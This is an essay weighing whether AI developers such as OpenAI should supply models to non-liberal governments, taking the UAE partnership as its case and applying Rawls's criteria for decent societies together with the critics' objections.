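# Should AI developers serve non-liberal governments that meet minimal standards of decency?

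## What the decision is and who makes it

In May 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, launched OpenAI for Countries to spread what it calls "democratic AI". The programme helps national governments build data centres and use OpenAI's models. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates whose hereditary rulers hold all political authority. The partnership is a prominent case of a decision that large AI developers now face about whether to serve a government that rejects liberal democracy and, if so, what to provide and on what conditions.

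A liberal government accepts equal political liberty and competitive elections as the basis of its rule. Non-liberal governments, which do not, range from monarchies with working courts and some protection for religious minorities to regimes that rule by torture. An answer that suits one of these may be badly wrong for another, so much of the argument depends on whether there is a standard of decency that a government can meet without being a democracy.

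### What OpenAI promised, and the objection

At the launch, OpenAI (2025) described democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples included people's freedom to choose how they direct AI and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Partner countries would get help with data centres on their own soil, a ChatGPT customized for their citizens and a start-up fund financed with local and OpenAI money. In return, they would invest in Stargate, the company's huge computing project in the United States. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

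The Emirati deal followed within weeks. It centres on a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The UAE would use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport, and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The main local partner is the AI company G42, whose chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 pays for the site, and OpenAI and Oracle run it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI commits to mega data center in UAE*.

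Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University, objected in the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* that "democratic rails" are hard to imagine in the UAE, a country hostile to free expression. The US State Department has itself documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, gives the country 18 points out of 100 in *United Arab Emirates* (2026). Political parties are illegal, and voters take part only in limited elections to a federal advisory body. An unnamed political adviser, in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* (2025), said that any existing restriction on speech would apply to OpenAI too. An anonymous remark in a secondary report is weak evidence, but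 it is hard to see how a company operating under Emirati law could avoid those restrictions.

Other criticism focused more on the US government than on the UAE's. In *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, Schaake argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was collaborating with a US administration that itself undermines democratic principles.

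OpenAI based its case on rivalry with China. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was a "window" in which to influence the choice.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "democratic" describes. If it describes the customer, choosing the UAE contradicts the slogan. But OpenAI mostly applies the word to the technology, meaning where it comes from and how people use it. In that sense, a monarchy could buy democratic AI without contradiction, so long as nobody in its government used the AI to amass control. The promise then depends on OpenAI's ability to find out what a ministry does with a model and to stop misuse. That ability varies a great deal with the form of the service.

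### Five ways of serving a government

The lightest form of service is consumer access, where residents can use ChatGPT but the government is not a customer. The developer chooses which machines run the model, sets the rules for its behaviour, and can change or withdraw it overnight. The state influences the service through its laws, which may forbid certain content or block access. Refusing consumer access would mostly harm residents. An outside source of information may matter more to residents of the UAE, which Freedom House gives zero out of four for free and independent media, than to people elsewhere.

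Licensing means giving a government access to an existing model under contract, without changing how the model behaves. In Abu Dhabi, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against the emirate's rules. The government has put some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and a first pilot is running on food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Under such a licence, the developer still owns and updates the model and can stop supplying it. Its main loss is knowledge of the consequences. Even if the developer knew every question a ministry asked about an applicant, it would not know what happened to the applicant afterwards.

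The Abu Dhabi permit checks also involve local inference, meaning that the computing a model does each time it answers happens on computers inside the customer's country. Under OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the work on graphics processors, the chips that run the model, stays in the UAE, but signing users in, routing their requests and analysing usage may happen elsewhere. OpenAI offers only one model this way in the UAE, GPT-5.2, and leaves out features such as image generation. Because parts of the service may run elsewhere, the company could probably still switch it off from abroad. In its security principles for the programme, OpenAI also promises that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will evaluate the risks before each new deployment because some advanced models may be too risky for some sites. Local inference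 adds a physical risk, since the model runs on machines that the state's police and soldiers can reach, and the developer has to rely on its security measures to protect it.

Tuning goes further, because it changes the model's behaviour for one customer or country through further training, standing instructions or filters. Companies often call this localization. OpenAI has piloted a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, and it has worked with G42 on a version for the Emirati government, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The developer keeps control of the technical work but now shares with a government the decision about how the model should answer. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI said that localization may affect language or tone but may not change the substance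 or balance of the facts.

The last form is handing over the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run and retrain the model without asking anyone. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI offered governments its open-weight models, which anyone may download, to run and customize on their own infrastructure. Core42, a G42 company, has since deployed them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Core42 Deploys OpenAI GPT-OSS Models for Sovereign AI Access*. After such a release, the developer cannot monitor the model's use, correct the model or take it back. OpenAI also made the weights available to every government at once, including the UAE, Estonia and governments it would never sign a contract with. If a developer instead transferred weights privately to a single government, it would at least choose who received them.

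These services are ordered from the most developer control to the least, which only roughly matches how much work each one takes. Tuning a model for a ministry takes more continuing work than publishing weights does, and it gives the developer a larger part in shaping what the government gets. The UAE already has most of these services, and would have all of them if it got a tuned model. So "Should OpenAI serve the UAE?" is several questions, and a person could reasonably say yes to ChatGPT for residents and no to a tuned model for the state.

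### Who decides what

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an audience in Malaysia how the company divides the work with partner countries: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). His description leaves out the US government, which can forbid OpenAI from exporting its technology.

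Export law governs which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. OpenAI told Axios at the launch that it would work closely with the US government, which holds these powers, to decide where to deploy its technology. The import of advanced chips for the Abu Dhabi site was also subject to negotiation with the Trump administration. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies two of Washington's reasons for agreeing: to tie the Gulf's digital infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology, and to open new markets. Neither reason concerns how the Emirates treat the people who live there. The US may also keep some power over the buyer after the sale. Schaake pointed out that Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from Maxar, an American company, in March 2025, while the administration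 was pressing Ukraine to negotiate, and warned that Washington could one day use AI services in the same way.

When the law permits a sale, the developer still chooses whether to make it, which form of service to offer and what to write into the contract. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI calls eligibility "only a threshold" and says that sustained misalignment with a partner may lead it to narrow, suspend or end the partnership. The supplier of a hosted model has much the same power to restrict or end service to a permit office as to a national security partner.

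The customer state decides the rest. It chooses the tasks, supplies the data, makes the laws that apply to users on its territory and acts on the AI's answers. It may also have other suppliers. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations expects the Chinese AI systems already used in Emirati surveillance to remain there for years, according to MEA Tech Watch.

In the Emirati case, the parties also have ties to each other. A senior member of the ruling family chairs G42, so the commercial partner is closely tied to the state. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought into OpenAI in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, so when OpenAI judges this customer, it is judging one of its own investors.

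### Where the question is hard

The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asked how far a liberal society should tolerate societies that are not liberal. Toleration is a demanding word in Rawls's hands. It means applying no military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a society change its ways, and it also means treating that society as an equal member in good standing of the community of peoples. Rawls sorted societies into five kinds:

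- Liberal societies are constitutional democracies that treat their members as free and equal citizens.
- Decent societies are not liberal, but they are peaceful, secure basic human rights and give their members a real hearing in political decisions.
- Benevolent absolutisms respect most human rights and deny their people any meaningful part in those decisions.
- Burdened societies face historical, social and economic conditions that put a liberal or decent order out of reach for now.
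- Outlaw states refuse to comply with the law between peoples, for example by aggression or by grave violations of human rights.

Rawls was writing about the foreign policy of societies, and applying his ideas to a company takes further argument. Still, the scheme helps locate the difficulty. A liberal government's form is no reason to refuse it a model, though a particular use may be, since democracies can also run mass surveillance programmes. For an outlaw state, the presumption is against supplying one. Rawls holds that liberal and decent peoples do not tolerate such states, so a developer that refuses to equip one shows no disrespect that needs defending. Burdened societies raise a separate issue, since Rawls thinks well-ordered peoples owe them assistance, and poverty or weak institutions are no reason to shun a government.

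That leaves decent societies and benevolent absolutisms, where there are good reasons both to serve the government and to refuse. Rawls argues that withholding respect from a decent society wounds its members, causes resentment and may stifle reforms it would have made on its own. Yet a model that helps officials work faster also strengthens rulers whom no electorate can remove. This worry is greater under a benevolent absolutism, because the people who will live with the system have had no say in whether their government should acquire it. Rawls allows such a society to defend itself in war but does not count it as well-ordered, and he says little about ordinary dealings with it.

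It can also be hard to tell which kind of government a developer is dealing with. The UAE's Freedom House score of 18 out of 100 is not enough to determine whether it is a decent society in Rawls's sense. Political rights account for 40 of the 100 points, and more than half of those concern elections, parties and opposition, which Rawls does not require of a decent society. The other 60 points are for civil liberties, which overlap much more with the rights he does require, and the UAE scores 13 of those 60.

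## Rawls's test for a decent non-liberal society

In §§7 to 12 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls sets out his criteria for a decent society, gives his reasons for tolerating societies that meet them, and describes an imaginary country that would. How much a society gains by meeting the criteria depends on what toleration requires of others.

### How much toleration requires

Tolerating a society means refraining from sanctions and, more demandingly, treating it as an equal member in good standing. This equal standing brings rights and duties, which Rawls describes on page 59. Liberal societies are to cooperate with the tolerated society and assist it. The tolerated society in turn has a "duty of civility" to explain its actions with reasons that suit dealings among peoples generally, not reasons that count only within its own religion or philosophy. Oberdick (2018), in *On Rawls's The Law of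 Peoples*, adds that toleration in this sense commits liberal peoples to taking part in international institutions alongside decent ones.

Rawls argues that a liberal government should not offer other peoples subsidies to become more liberal, because self-determination is an important good and foreign policy should not even look coercive (pp. 84–85). Private citizens may raise money for that purpose, and a decent society may ask for a loan to pay for reforms. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, takes this passage as evidence that toleration rules out some non-coercive pressure. However, Rawls says that liberal peoples have a right to raise objections to a decent society (p. 84).

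### Why being non-liberal is not enough to justify sanctions

Rawls argues that liberals cannot assume a society is open to sanctions just because it fails to treat its members as truly free and equal. Citizens of liberal societies disagree about which liberal theory of justice is best, but they agree that non-liberal societies fail in this way. Many liberals would find it natural to conclude that such societies are always open to some form of sanction, and that liberal foreign policy should gradually make every society liberal. Rawls accepts the premise, and says himself that a decent society does not treat its members equally (p. 83). But he replies that the inference begs the question (p. 60), because a theory of relations between peoples has to work out whether this failing exposes a society to sanctions.

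The reply is fair, though it only shows that the conclusion needs an argument. Rawls bases his own conclusion partly on the idea that peoples are equals. He imagines their representatives choosing rules for dealing with one another without knowing how large, populous, strong or rich in resources their own societies are. No representative would accept a loss to one people because others gained more, so they would reject utilitarian principles. *In or Out?* (Huseby, 2018) lists the eight principles they would choose, which include independence, keeping treaties, non-intervention, war only in self-defence, respect for human rights, and assistance to peoples in unfavourable conditions. Rawls argues on page 69 that representatives of decent peoples would adopt the same eight, because these peoples don't wage aggressive wars, they value trade, and their representatives want to protect their members'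 human rights.

Rawls argues that a government can reasonably demand equal treatment from other governments even if it treats its own members unequally. He compares governments to churches and universities. It can make sense to consult the hierarchical Catholic Church and the non-hierarchical Congregational churches as equals on some policy questions. Universities can likewise have equal standing whether they choose their presidents by a general vote or by consulting recognized groups. These examples show that equality between organisations need not depend on equality inside them. They help less with states, because people who dislike a church's hierarchy can usually leave, while leaving a country is much harder.

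Rawls also draws an analogy with toleration at home. A liberal state respects its citizens' religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, as long as people pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice. A liberal people should likewise accept a non-liberal society whose institutions meet certain conditions and whose members honour a reasonable law between peoples. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* reports that critics think the analogy fails because only toleration at home takes place within a liberal framework.

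The remaining consideration is that denying respect to a decent people harms that people and its members. Rawls thinks that anyone who would deny it needs strong reasons, and that the obvious ones are missing when a society protects human rights and consults its members. He adds on page 61 that it is good for people to belong to a particular culture and take part in its civic life, which is a reason to let peoples run their own affairs. He also argues that if liberal democracy is the better system, as he believes, liberals should be confident that a decent society may move towards it on its own. He offers no historical evidence for that prediction in §7.

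Meeting these criteria does not make a society just. Rawls concedes on page 62 that a world containing decent non-liberal societies falls short by liberal principles, but he holds that mutual respect among peoples outweighs the shortfall. That is plausible only if the shortfall is limited, and the criteria are meant to limit it.

### The criteria for peace and human rights

On page 67, Rawls leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets the criteria deserves toleration, and conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would say yes. He does not deduce the criteria from a definition of decency.

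The first criterion is that the society has no aggressive aims. It must pursue its ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means, and go to war only in self-defence. A religion may shape its whole government, and the society may seek wider influence, but only in ways that respect other societies' independence, including their religious and civil liberties. Rawls contrasts such a society with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

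The second criterion concerns law at home, and its first part is that the legal system secures human rights for everyone. The rights that Rawls names on page 65 are few:

- life, including the means of subsistence and security;
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- personal property;
- formal equality, meaning that similar cases get similar treatment.

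An established religion may have privileges, but no one may persecute other religions or deny their followers the conditions they need to practise in peace and without fear. Because religious freedom may be unequal, a decent society must also allow people to emigrate and help them do so.

Rawls's list is longer than it looks. In a footnote on page 80, he says that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, may all count as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation". They prohibit torture and arbitrary arrest and protect fair trials, privacy and freedom of movement. Huseby reads the footnote as specifying the shorter list, which seems right. But what the articles require of a decent state depends heavily on how they are interpreted. For example, Article 7 guarantees everyone equal protection of the law without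 discrimination, while Rawls would let a decent state reserve its highest offices for members of one religion.

Rawls's test omits much of what a liberal constitution protects. According to Katzer, the main omissions are equal status, a general ban on discrimination, unrestricted freedom of speech and association, and the right to vote in free elections with equal suffrage. Rawls also leaves out social security and equal pay for equal work, which he thinks presuppose particular kinds of institutions.

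| Area | What a decent society must secure | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Enough liberty to practise any religion without fear | Equal liberty of conscience; separation of religion and state |
| Speech | Freedom of thought; a hearing for dissent during consultation | Full freedom of expression |
| Political power | A say through a representative group | One person, one vote; equal access to high office |
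| Equality | Similar treatment of similar cases | Equal citizenship; general protection from discrimination |
| Economic life | Subsistence; personal property | Social security; equal pay for equal work |

Rawls says on page 68 that the rights on his list are necessary for any system of social cooperation, and that where a state regularly violates them there is only command by force. He therefore thinks nobody can dismiss them as peculiarly liberal or Western. Katzer objects that this explains why these rights are on the list but not why others are absent. On Katzer's reconstruction, self-determination explains their absence. People's attachment to their own political institutions can outweigh the value of spreading liberal ones, but only while those institutions do enough for their members to count as cooperation at all.

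### The criteria for law, officials and consultation

The second part of the criterion for domestic law is that the law imposes genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory. Rawls draws here on the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who distinguished a system of law from a system of coercive commands. Members of a decent society may not think of themselves as equal citizens, but they can see their legal duties as fitting an idea of justice that takes everyone's fundamental interests into account, which gives them a reason to obey that slaves lack.

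Judges and other officials must also believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that this idea of justice guides the law. An official who sees the state systematically violate people's rights could not reasonably believe this, even if the belief were sincere. Rawls ties the belief to conduct, which helps outsiders, who cannot inspect what officials believe. He says officials must show their good faith by being willing to defend the law's demands in public, with the courts as a forum (p. 67).

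Finally, the society needs a way of finding out what its members' interests are, which Rawls calls a consultation hierarchy (pp. 71–72). Each person belongs to a group, and each group has a body that takes part in an established consultation procedure. At some stage, often when a group selects its representatives, people have the right to express political dissent. The government must take a group's dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply, and officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent. Dissenters who find the reply unsatisfactory may protest again if they explain why, and they should then get a fuller answer. Their dissent must stay within the basic framework of the society's idea of justice, which might exclude someone who rejects the authority of the state religion altogether.

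Rawls suggests that a society might use an argument like that of the German philosopher Hegel to defend consulting groups instead of counting votes. On this view, people tend to think about their private economic concerns when they vote as individuals, but consider the broader interests of political life when they take part as members of a group. Rawls reports the argument without endorsing it. It matters to his case mainly as a sign that a thoughtful people could prefer consultation for reasons other than keeping a ruler in power.

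Some forms of consultation would not qualify. In a footnote on page 72, Rawls observes that when a caliph consulted people, it was often to obtain a pledge of loyalty from his subjects or to see how strong the opposition was. He could do either without answering the objections of the people he consulted.

Rawls is less clear about how representatives are chosen. On page 77 he requires only that each body contain some of the group's own members, but when he restates the criteria on page 88 he refers to "elected bodies". The two passages are compatible if each group elects its own representatives, which would still fall well short of a national election with equal votes. For women and others who have suffered long oppression, he suggests drawing a majority of their representatives from the people whose rights the society has violated. He also allows for decent societies with some other arrangement,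 as long as it gives people a substantial political role.

### Kazanistan, criterion by criterion

On pages 75 to 78, Rawls imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that meets all of these criteria. It is peaceful abroad, and its rulers have not sought empire or territory, partly because its theologians interpret jihad as spiritual and moral, not military.

The people of Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society, have basic rights but not equal ones. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims may hold the higher political and judicial offices. Followers of other religions practise them without fear and keep most other civic rights. The state encourages them to have a flourishing cultural life, and they can reach the higher ranks of the armed forces. A liberal democracy could not exclude them from office, but the exclusion is compatible with Rawls's list of human rights,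 which contains no right to equal political participation.

The main evidence that Kazanistan's law imposes genuine duties is the loyalty of its minorities. Its rulers believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will stay loyal unless it treats them unfairly. Non-Muslims have supported the government in times of danger. Rawls stipulates that these minorities are not afraid. Otherwise their loyalty would be poor evidence, since frightened people can look loyal too.

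Dissent over the position of women led to important reforms after the judiciary agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of justice. This shows the officials' good faith, because judges who only pretended to believe in that idea would have had little reason to agree.

Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy comes close to satisfying six guidelines:

- The rulers consult all groups.
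- Every member of the people belongs to a group.
- Each group's body includes some of its own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
- The rulers weigh the views of each body, and officials explain and justify the decision if someone calls on them to do so.
- The decision follows the country's special priorities, one of which is to be a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
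- Those priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation with explicit and fair terms.

Representatives raise their objections in assemblies, where the government has to reply. Consultation with any of the bodies may influence the outcome.

Kazanistan shows that the criteria are consistent with one another, but not that any government has ever met them. Rawls acknowledges this on page 75, where he calls his remarks conceptual. He cites the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a precedent, but this supports only the part about religion, not the part about consultation. He also assumes that the rulers do not let themselves become corrupt, either by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake, and no electorate could remove them if they did.

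### Kazanistan without consultation

Suppose Kazanistan's rulers close the assemblies and dissolve the bodies that represent each group, but change nothing else. People keep their religion, property and safety, the courts still treat similar cases similarly, and the army still threatens nobody. Kazanistan is now a benevolent absolutism, because its people no longer have a meaningful role in political decisions. An enlightened ruler could still improve the position of women, but women would have no institution through which to demand the change, and nobody would be obliged to answer them.

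The loss also affects the other criteria for law at home. According to *Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in Cambridge University Press's lexicon of Rawls's terms, social cooperation requires people to give one another reasons, and political decisions that come entirely from one side are only an exercise of power, however benevolent. Officials might still sincerely believe they serve the common good, but they would not have to defend that belief to the people it concerns. Huseby argues, conversely, that a benevolent absolutism would become decent if it set up a proper consultation hierarchy. Even without one, Huseby allows, its law could impose some moral duties, for example where it protects valuable rights.

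Rawls mentions benevolent absolutisms in only three places, on pages 4, 63 and 92, so part of their treatment has to come from his general principles. It amounts to this:

- A benevolent absolutism has the right to defend itself in war, as does any society that is not aggressive and honours human rights.
- Other peoples may not impose diplomatic or economic sanctions on it or use military force to change it. This follows from page 80, where Rawls makes the fulfilment of human rights sufficient to exclude all three.
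- It is not an equal member in good standing of the society of peoples, because it is not well-ordered.
- It has no claim to the assistance that well-ordered peoples owe to burdened societies. Huseby infers this from its ability to become well-ordered without help.

Such a state therefore gets the restraint that toleration involves, but not the recognition. These principles allow ordinary trade with it without requiring the cooperation that a decent people can expect. Incentives to reform also seem permissible, because Rawls's case against them concerns decent societies, and he says on page 93 that the long-run aim of well-ordered peoples is to bring every society into full membership.

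Rawls's wording leaves some doubt about whether benevolent absolutisms are protected from sanctions. On pages 4 and 92 he says that they honour human rights, but on page 63 he says "most" human rights, and a state that violates some of them does not clearly qualify for the protection on page 80. Huseby rejects the reading that the missing right is political participation, since on page 92 Rawls describes these states as honouring human rights while denying their people a political role.

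Critics have attacked the halfway position from both sides. Maffettone (2016), in *Should We Tolerate Benevolent Absolutisms?*, argues that Rawls gives no conclusive reason for refusing such states full toleration. Huseby, by contrast, would make political participation a human right, which could justify mild sanctions. The dispute may have practical consequences, since Huseby lists Qatar, for most years between 1978 and 2006, among states that shared important features with a benevolent absolutism.

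### The criteria as questions

A society is decent if the answer to every question here is yes. One that meets the requirements for peace and human rights but not for consultation is a benevolent absolutism. Rawls explains on page 90 that even a peaceful state is an outlaw if its policy is to violate a minority's human rights.

1. Does the government pursue its aims abroad by peaceful means and go to war only in self-defence?
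2. When it seeks influence abroad, does it respect other societies' independence and their religious and civil liberties?
3. Do all its people have the means of subsistence?
4. Are they all safe from killing, torture and arbitrary arrest?
5. Are they all free from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation?
6. Can followers of every religion practise it in peace and without fear?
7. Does the state allow people to emigrate, and help them where it can?
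8. Can everyone hold personal property?
9. Do the courts treat similar cases similarly?
10. Can people in every group reasonably see the law as imposing moral duties, and not only as commands that rest on force?
11. Do judges and officials defend the law publicly, in a way that shows a sincere and reasonable belief that it serves the common good?
12. Does every group, including women and minorities, have representatives from among its own members whom the rulers must consult?
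13. Can that consultation influence the decision?
14. Do people have a right to dissent during it, and do officials answer the substance of their objections?
15. Can dissenters who find the answer unsatisfactory protest again and get a fuller reply?

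## Whether the test asks too little or too much

Rawls expected most reasonable citizens of a liberal society to accept his criteria for a decent one, but many philosophers did not. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, reports that cosmopolitan writers find the criteria too lax, while cultural relativists see them as an expression of Western imperialism. Cosmopolitans hold that individual persons are the ultimate units of moral concern, so peoples and states matter only because their members do. On this view, a government could meet every criterion and still not deserve the respect that Rawls would give it. If the relativists are right, a developer that applies the criteria to Abu Dhabi or Doha is imposing a foreign standard.

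### The people who disagree with their own government

Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, argues that Rawls abandons the dissenters inside decent societies:

1. Every society contains people who reject its political order, and in a decent society some of them want to be free and equal citizens.
2. Their state denies them that status.
3. Toleration, in Rawls's sense, rules out taking the dissenters' side.
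4. Liberals owe support to people whose own state denies them their liberties.
5. So liberals should not tolerate decent societies in Rawls's sense.

Tan does not think a right to dissent during consultation solves the problem. If women can object to their subordinate position only through male heads of household or religious leaders, the hierarchy they object to controls their only channel for objecting. The example is a little unfair to Rawls, who wanted people from long-oppressed groups to hold a majority of their own group's seats. But the general worry still applies, because Rawls requires dissent to stay within the society's idea of justice, and some dissenters reject that idea. Tan is also suspicious of hierarchical societies with no visible dissent, since people who seem content may have been indoctrinated.

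The best reply comes from the philosopher David Reidy, quoted at length in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples* (Shang, 2021). Reidy argues that members of a decent society use their own moral judgement to shape its law, so the law is theirs in a sense that outsiders should respect. He adds that if only states with full democratic rights had a claim to be left alone, England and the United States would have had no such claim at the end of the nineteenth century, when they denied most women the vote. Other countries could then have justifiably used diplomatic or economic coercion, and perhaps force, to change that.

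This is a good argument against coercion, but Tan mostly opposes coercion too. Tan distinguishes between judging a society and enforcing the judgement, and thinks that military action to spread liberal rights would rarely be justified. Tan defends open criticism, negotiation, cultural exchange and trade incentives, with trade disincentives in some conditions. Criticizing Britain in 1900 for denying women the vote would have been much less strange than coercing it, and many suffragists might have welcomed criticism from foreign governments. Rawls also lets liberal peoples raise objections to decent peoples, so the remaining dispute is mostly about incentives and equal membership.

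Shang, who is sympathetic to Reidy's defence, finds a gap in it. Decent societies deserve respect largely because their officials listen to dissent and answer it. Yet Rawls's list of human rights stops at Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, just before the articles on freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and association. A government might therefore claim to honour the whole list while punishing people who criticize it outside the official procedure. Shang proposes treating societies that repress dissent as a separate category and revising the list of rights accordingly. That seems right, because it follows from Rawls's own reason for toleration. It would also make the test easier to apply, since arrests of critics are easier to verify than the sincerity of officials.

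### Whether peoples are like persons

Rawls compares tolerating a decent society with tolerating a citizen's religion. Critics think the comparison fails:

1. A liberal state respects its citizens' illiberal religious and moral views if those citizens accept a liberal constitution.
2. It does not extend the same respect to proposals for an illiberal constitution.
3. A decent society has an illiberal constitution.
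4. So toleration at home gives liberals no reason to accept a decent society as an equal.

Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, made an early version of this objection. Nussbaum (2003) develops it with the example of American Catholics, Buddhists and Muslims, whose doctrines are respected provided they accept the constitution's principles. People who reject those principles may still speak, but a simple majority vote cannot enact what the constitution forbids. Toleration at home therefore protects persons, but Nussbaum argues that Rawls's international version protects groups and lets the dominant group decide what everyone else is entitled to. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, traces the difference to Rawls's tendency to treat whole societies as moral agents with interests of their own.

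Rawls's right to emigrate does little to restore the comparison. Emigrants need another country to admit them, and Tan points out that Rawls gives no society a duty to do so and lets peoples limit immigration. Refugee law would not help either, because it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a society that persecuted its members would not be decent.

In *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, Porter (2012) defends Rawls without relying on the comparison. Porter argues that liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with the liberal principles that apply to them. Decent peoples comply with the principles for relations between peoples but cannot accept a fully liberal argument for them, so liberals should look for an argument that decent peoples can accept. In *Being Liberal Abroad*, Jenkins (2005) adds that Rawls's concern for peoples is ultimately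 a concern for persons. Liberals believe that people should be able to endorse the principles they live under, and many members of a decent society endorse principles that are not liberal. Using political power to press reforms on them may therefore be illiberal.

These defences work best if nearly everyone in the society supports its institutions. Rawls can stipulate that for Kazanistan, but a developer would have to find out whether it is true of a real country. Where support is divided, a justification that satisfies the government may not satisfy the dissenters who also live under the arrangement.

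### Whether a decent society must oppress its members

Simon Caney and Blain Neufeld argue that Rawls's idea of a decent society contradicts his own account of liberal politics. Maffettone's *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* sets out the objection and replies to it:

1. Rawls says that a democratic society could stay united around one religious or philosophical doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power.
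2. A decent society also contains people with different beliefs, and it bases its politics on one such doctrine.
3. So a decent society must be oppressive too, and cannot have the free support of its members that Rawls describes.

In reply, Maffettone distinguishes between limiting difference and oppressing people. Every state limits difference, and nobody can tell which limits are oppressive without an account of how states ought to use their power. The critics take their account from liberal constitutions, so they assume from the start that every society should be liberal. Maffettone also suggests that disagreement about religion and morality may be shallower in a decent society, because the deep disagreement Rawls had in mind develops under free institutions.

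The distinction is useful because reserving high office for members of one religion is unjust by liberal standards, but it is not the same as keeping people in fear. The suggestion about shallower disagreement is more worrying. If people agree partly because they have had little chance to hear alternatives, their agreement is weak evidence that they support the system. One benchmark for oppression that does not presuppose a liberal constitution is whether the state has to frighten or punish people to keep its official doctrine in place.

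### Women and subordinate groups

In *Women and the law of peoples*, Nussbaum (2002) objects that Rawls would have outsiders judge the same practices differently depending on which country they occur in. Suppose a province of a liberal federation gives women weaker property rights than men. Its laws violate the federal constitution, and liberals condemn them. The province then becomes independent and keeps its laws. If it meets the criteria for decency, Rawls would have liberals respect it as an equal. The women are treated as they were before, so Nussbaum concludes that Rawls has no good reason to reject a much richer set of norms for all societies.

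A defender of Rawls can reply that independence changes who has the authority to correct the injustice. That explains why federal judges can no longer strike down the province's laws, but it does not weaken the women's complaint. Nussbaum accepts the point about authority and separates the justification of a norm from its implementation. People everywhere may be entitled to equal property rights and political participation even if outsiders may not use force, or perhaps even economic sanctions, to secure them. Nussbaum bases this restraint partly on the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's idea that national sovereignty is an expression of human autonomy. Her view of what governments may do to a decent society is fairly close to Rawls's.

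Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls's principles are for peoples, but a state's population is often not a people in Rawls's sense. It may consist of several groups in conflict over land, language or power. Because representatives of whole peoples choose the principles, the principles leave out such conflicts and may not protect a weaker group from a stronger one that controls the state.

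Rawls has a partial answer, since a decent state must secure everyone's human rights and consult every group, so it could not enslave a minority or ignore it completely. But his criteria do not settle what should happen when a group wants autonomy or secession, or who counts as a member. Membership matters greatly in the Gulf, where foreign workers outnumber citizens in several states. A ruler could consult every group of citizens and still leave out most of the people a government AI system would affect.

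### What a longer list of rights would cost

Cosmopolitans can also put their objection by asking why liberal peoples, choosing principles among themselves, would settle for such a short list of human rights. Tan reports Thomas Pogge's view that these peoples would have no reason to leave out freedom of speech and democratic rights, which they already value at home. Rawls again replies that this begs the question against non-liberal societies. Tan thinks Rawls begs the question in their favor by letting an existing belief in toleration determine what justice requires.

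The philosopher Samuel Freeman, whom Tan also discusses, gives a better answer. He points out that the representatives in Rawls's thought experiment care only about justice in their own societies. They have reason to exclude outlaw states, which threaten everyone's peace, but no similar reason to require that other peaceful societies be liberal. Tan responds that the thought experiment should represent individuals instead of peoples. That would change the result, because individuals who did not know which country they would live in would want liberal rights everywhere.

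Maffettone adds that a longer list would reduce even liberal peoples' self-determination. Suppose a democracy suffers repeated terrorist attacks and wants to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. If international principles fixed the content of free speech, other countries would have a say in that decision. Maffettone argues that critics have to take this loss into account, but does not claim that Rawls strikes exactly the right balance.

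A long list of requirements in binding international law would limit governments' control over their own constitutions, which is a good reason to keep the list short. This is a much weaker reason for a supplier to use a short list when it chooses customers, because a government that fails the supplier's standard keeps control of its constitution and can look for another supplier.

### The charge that the standard is Western

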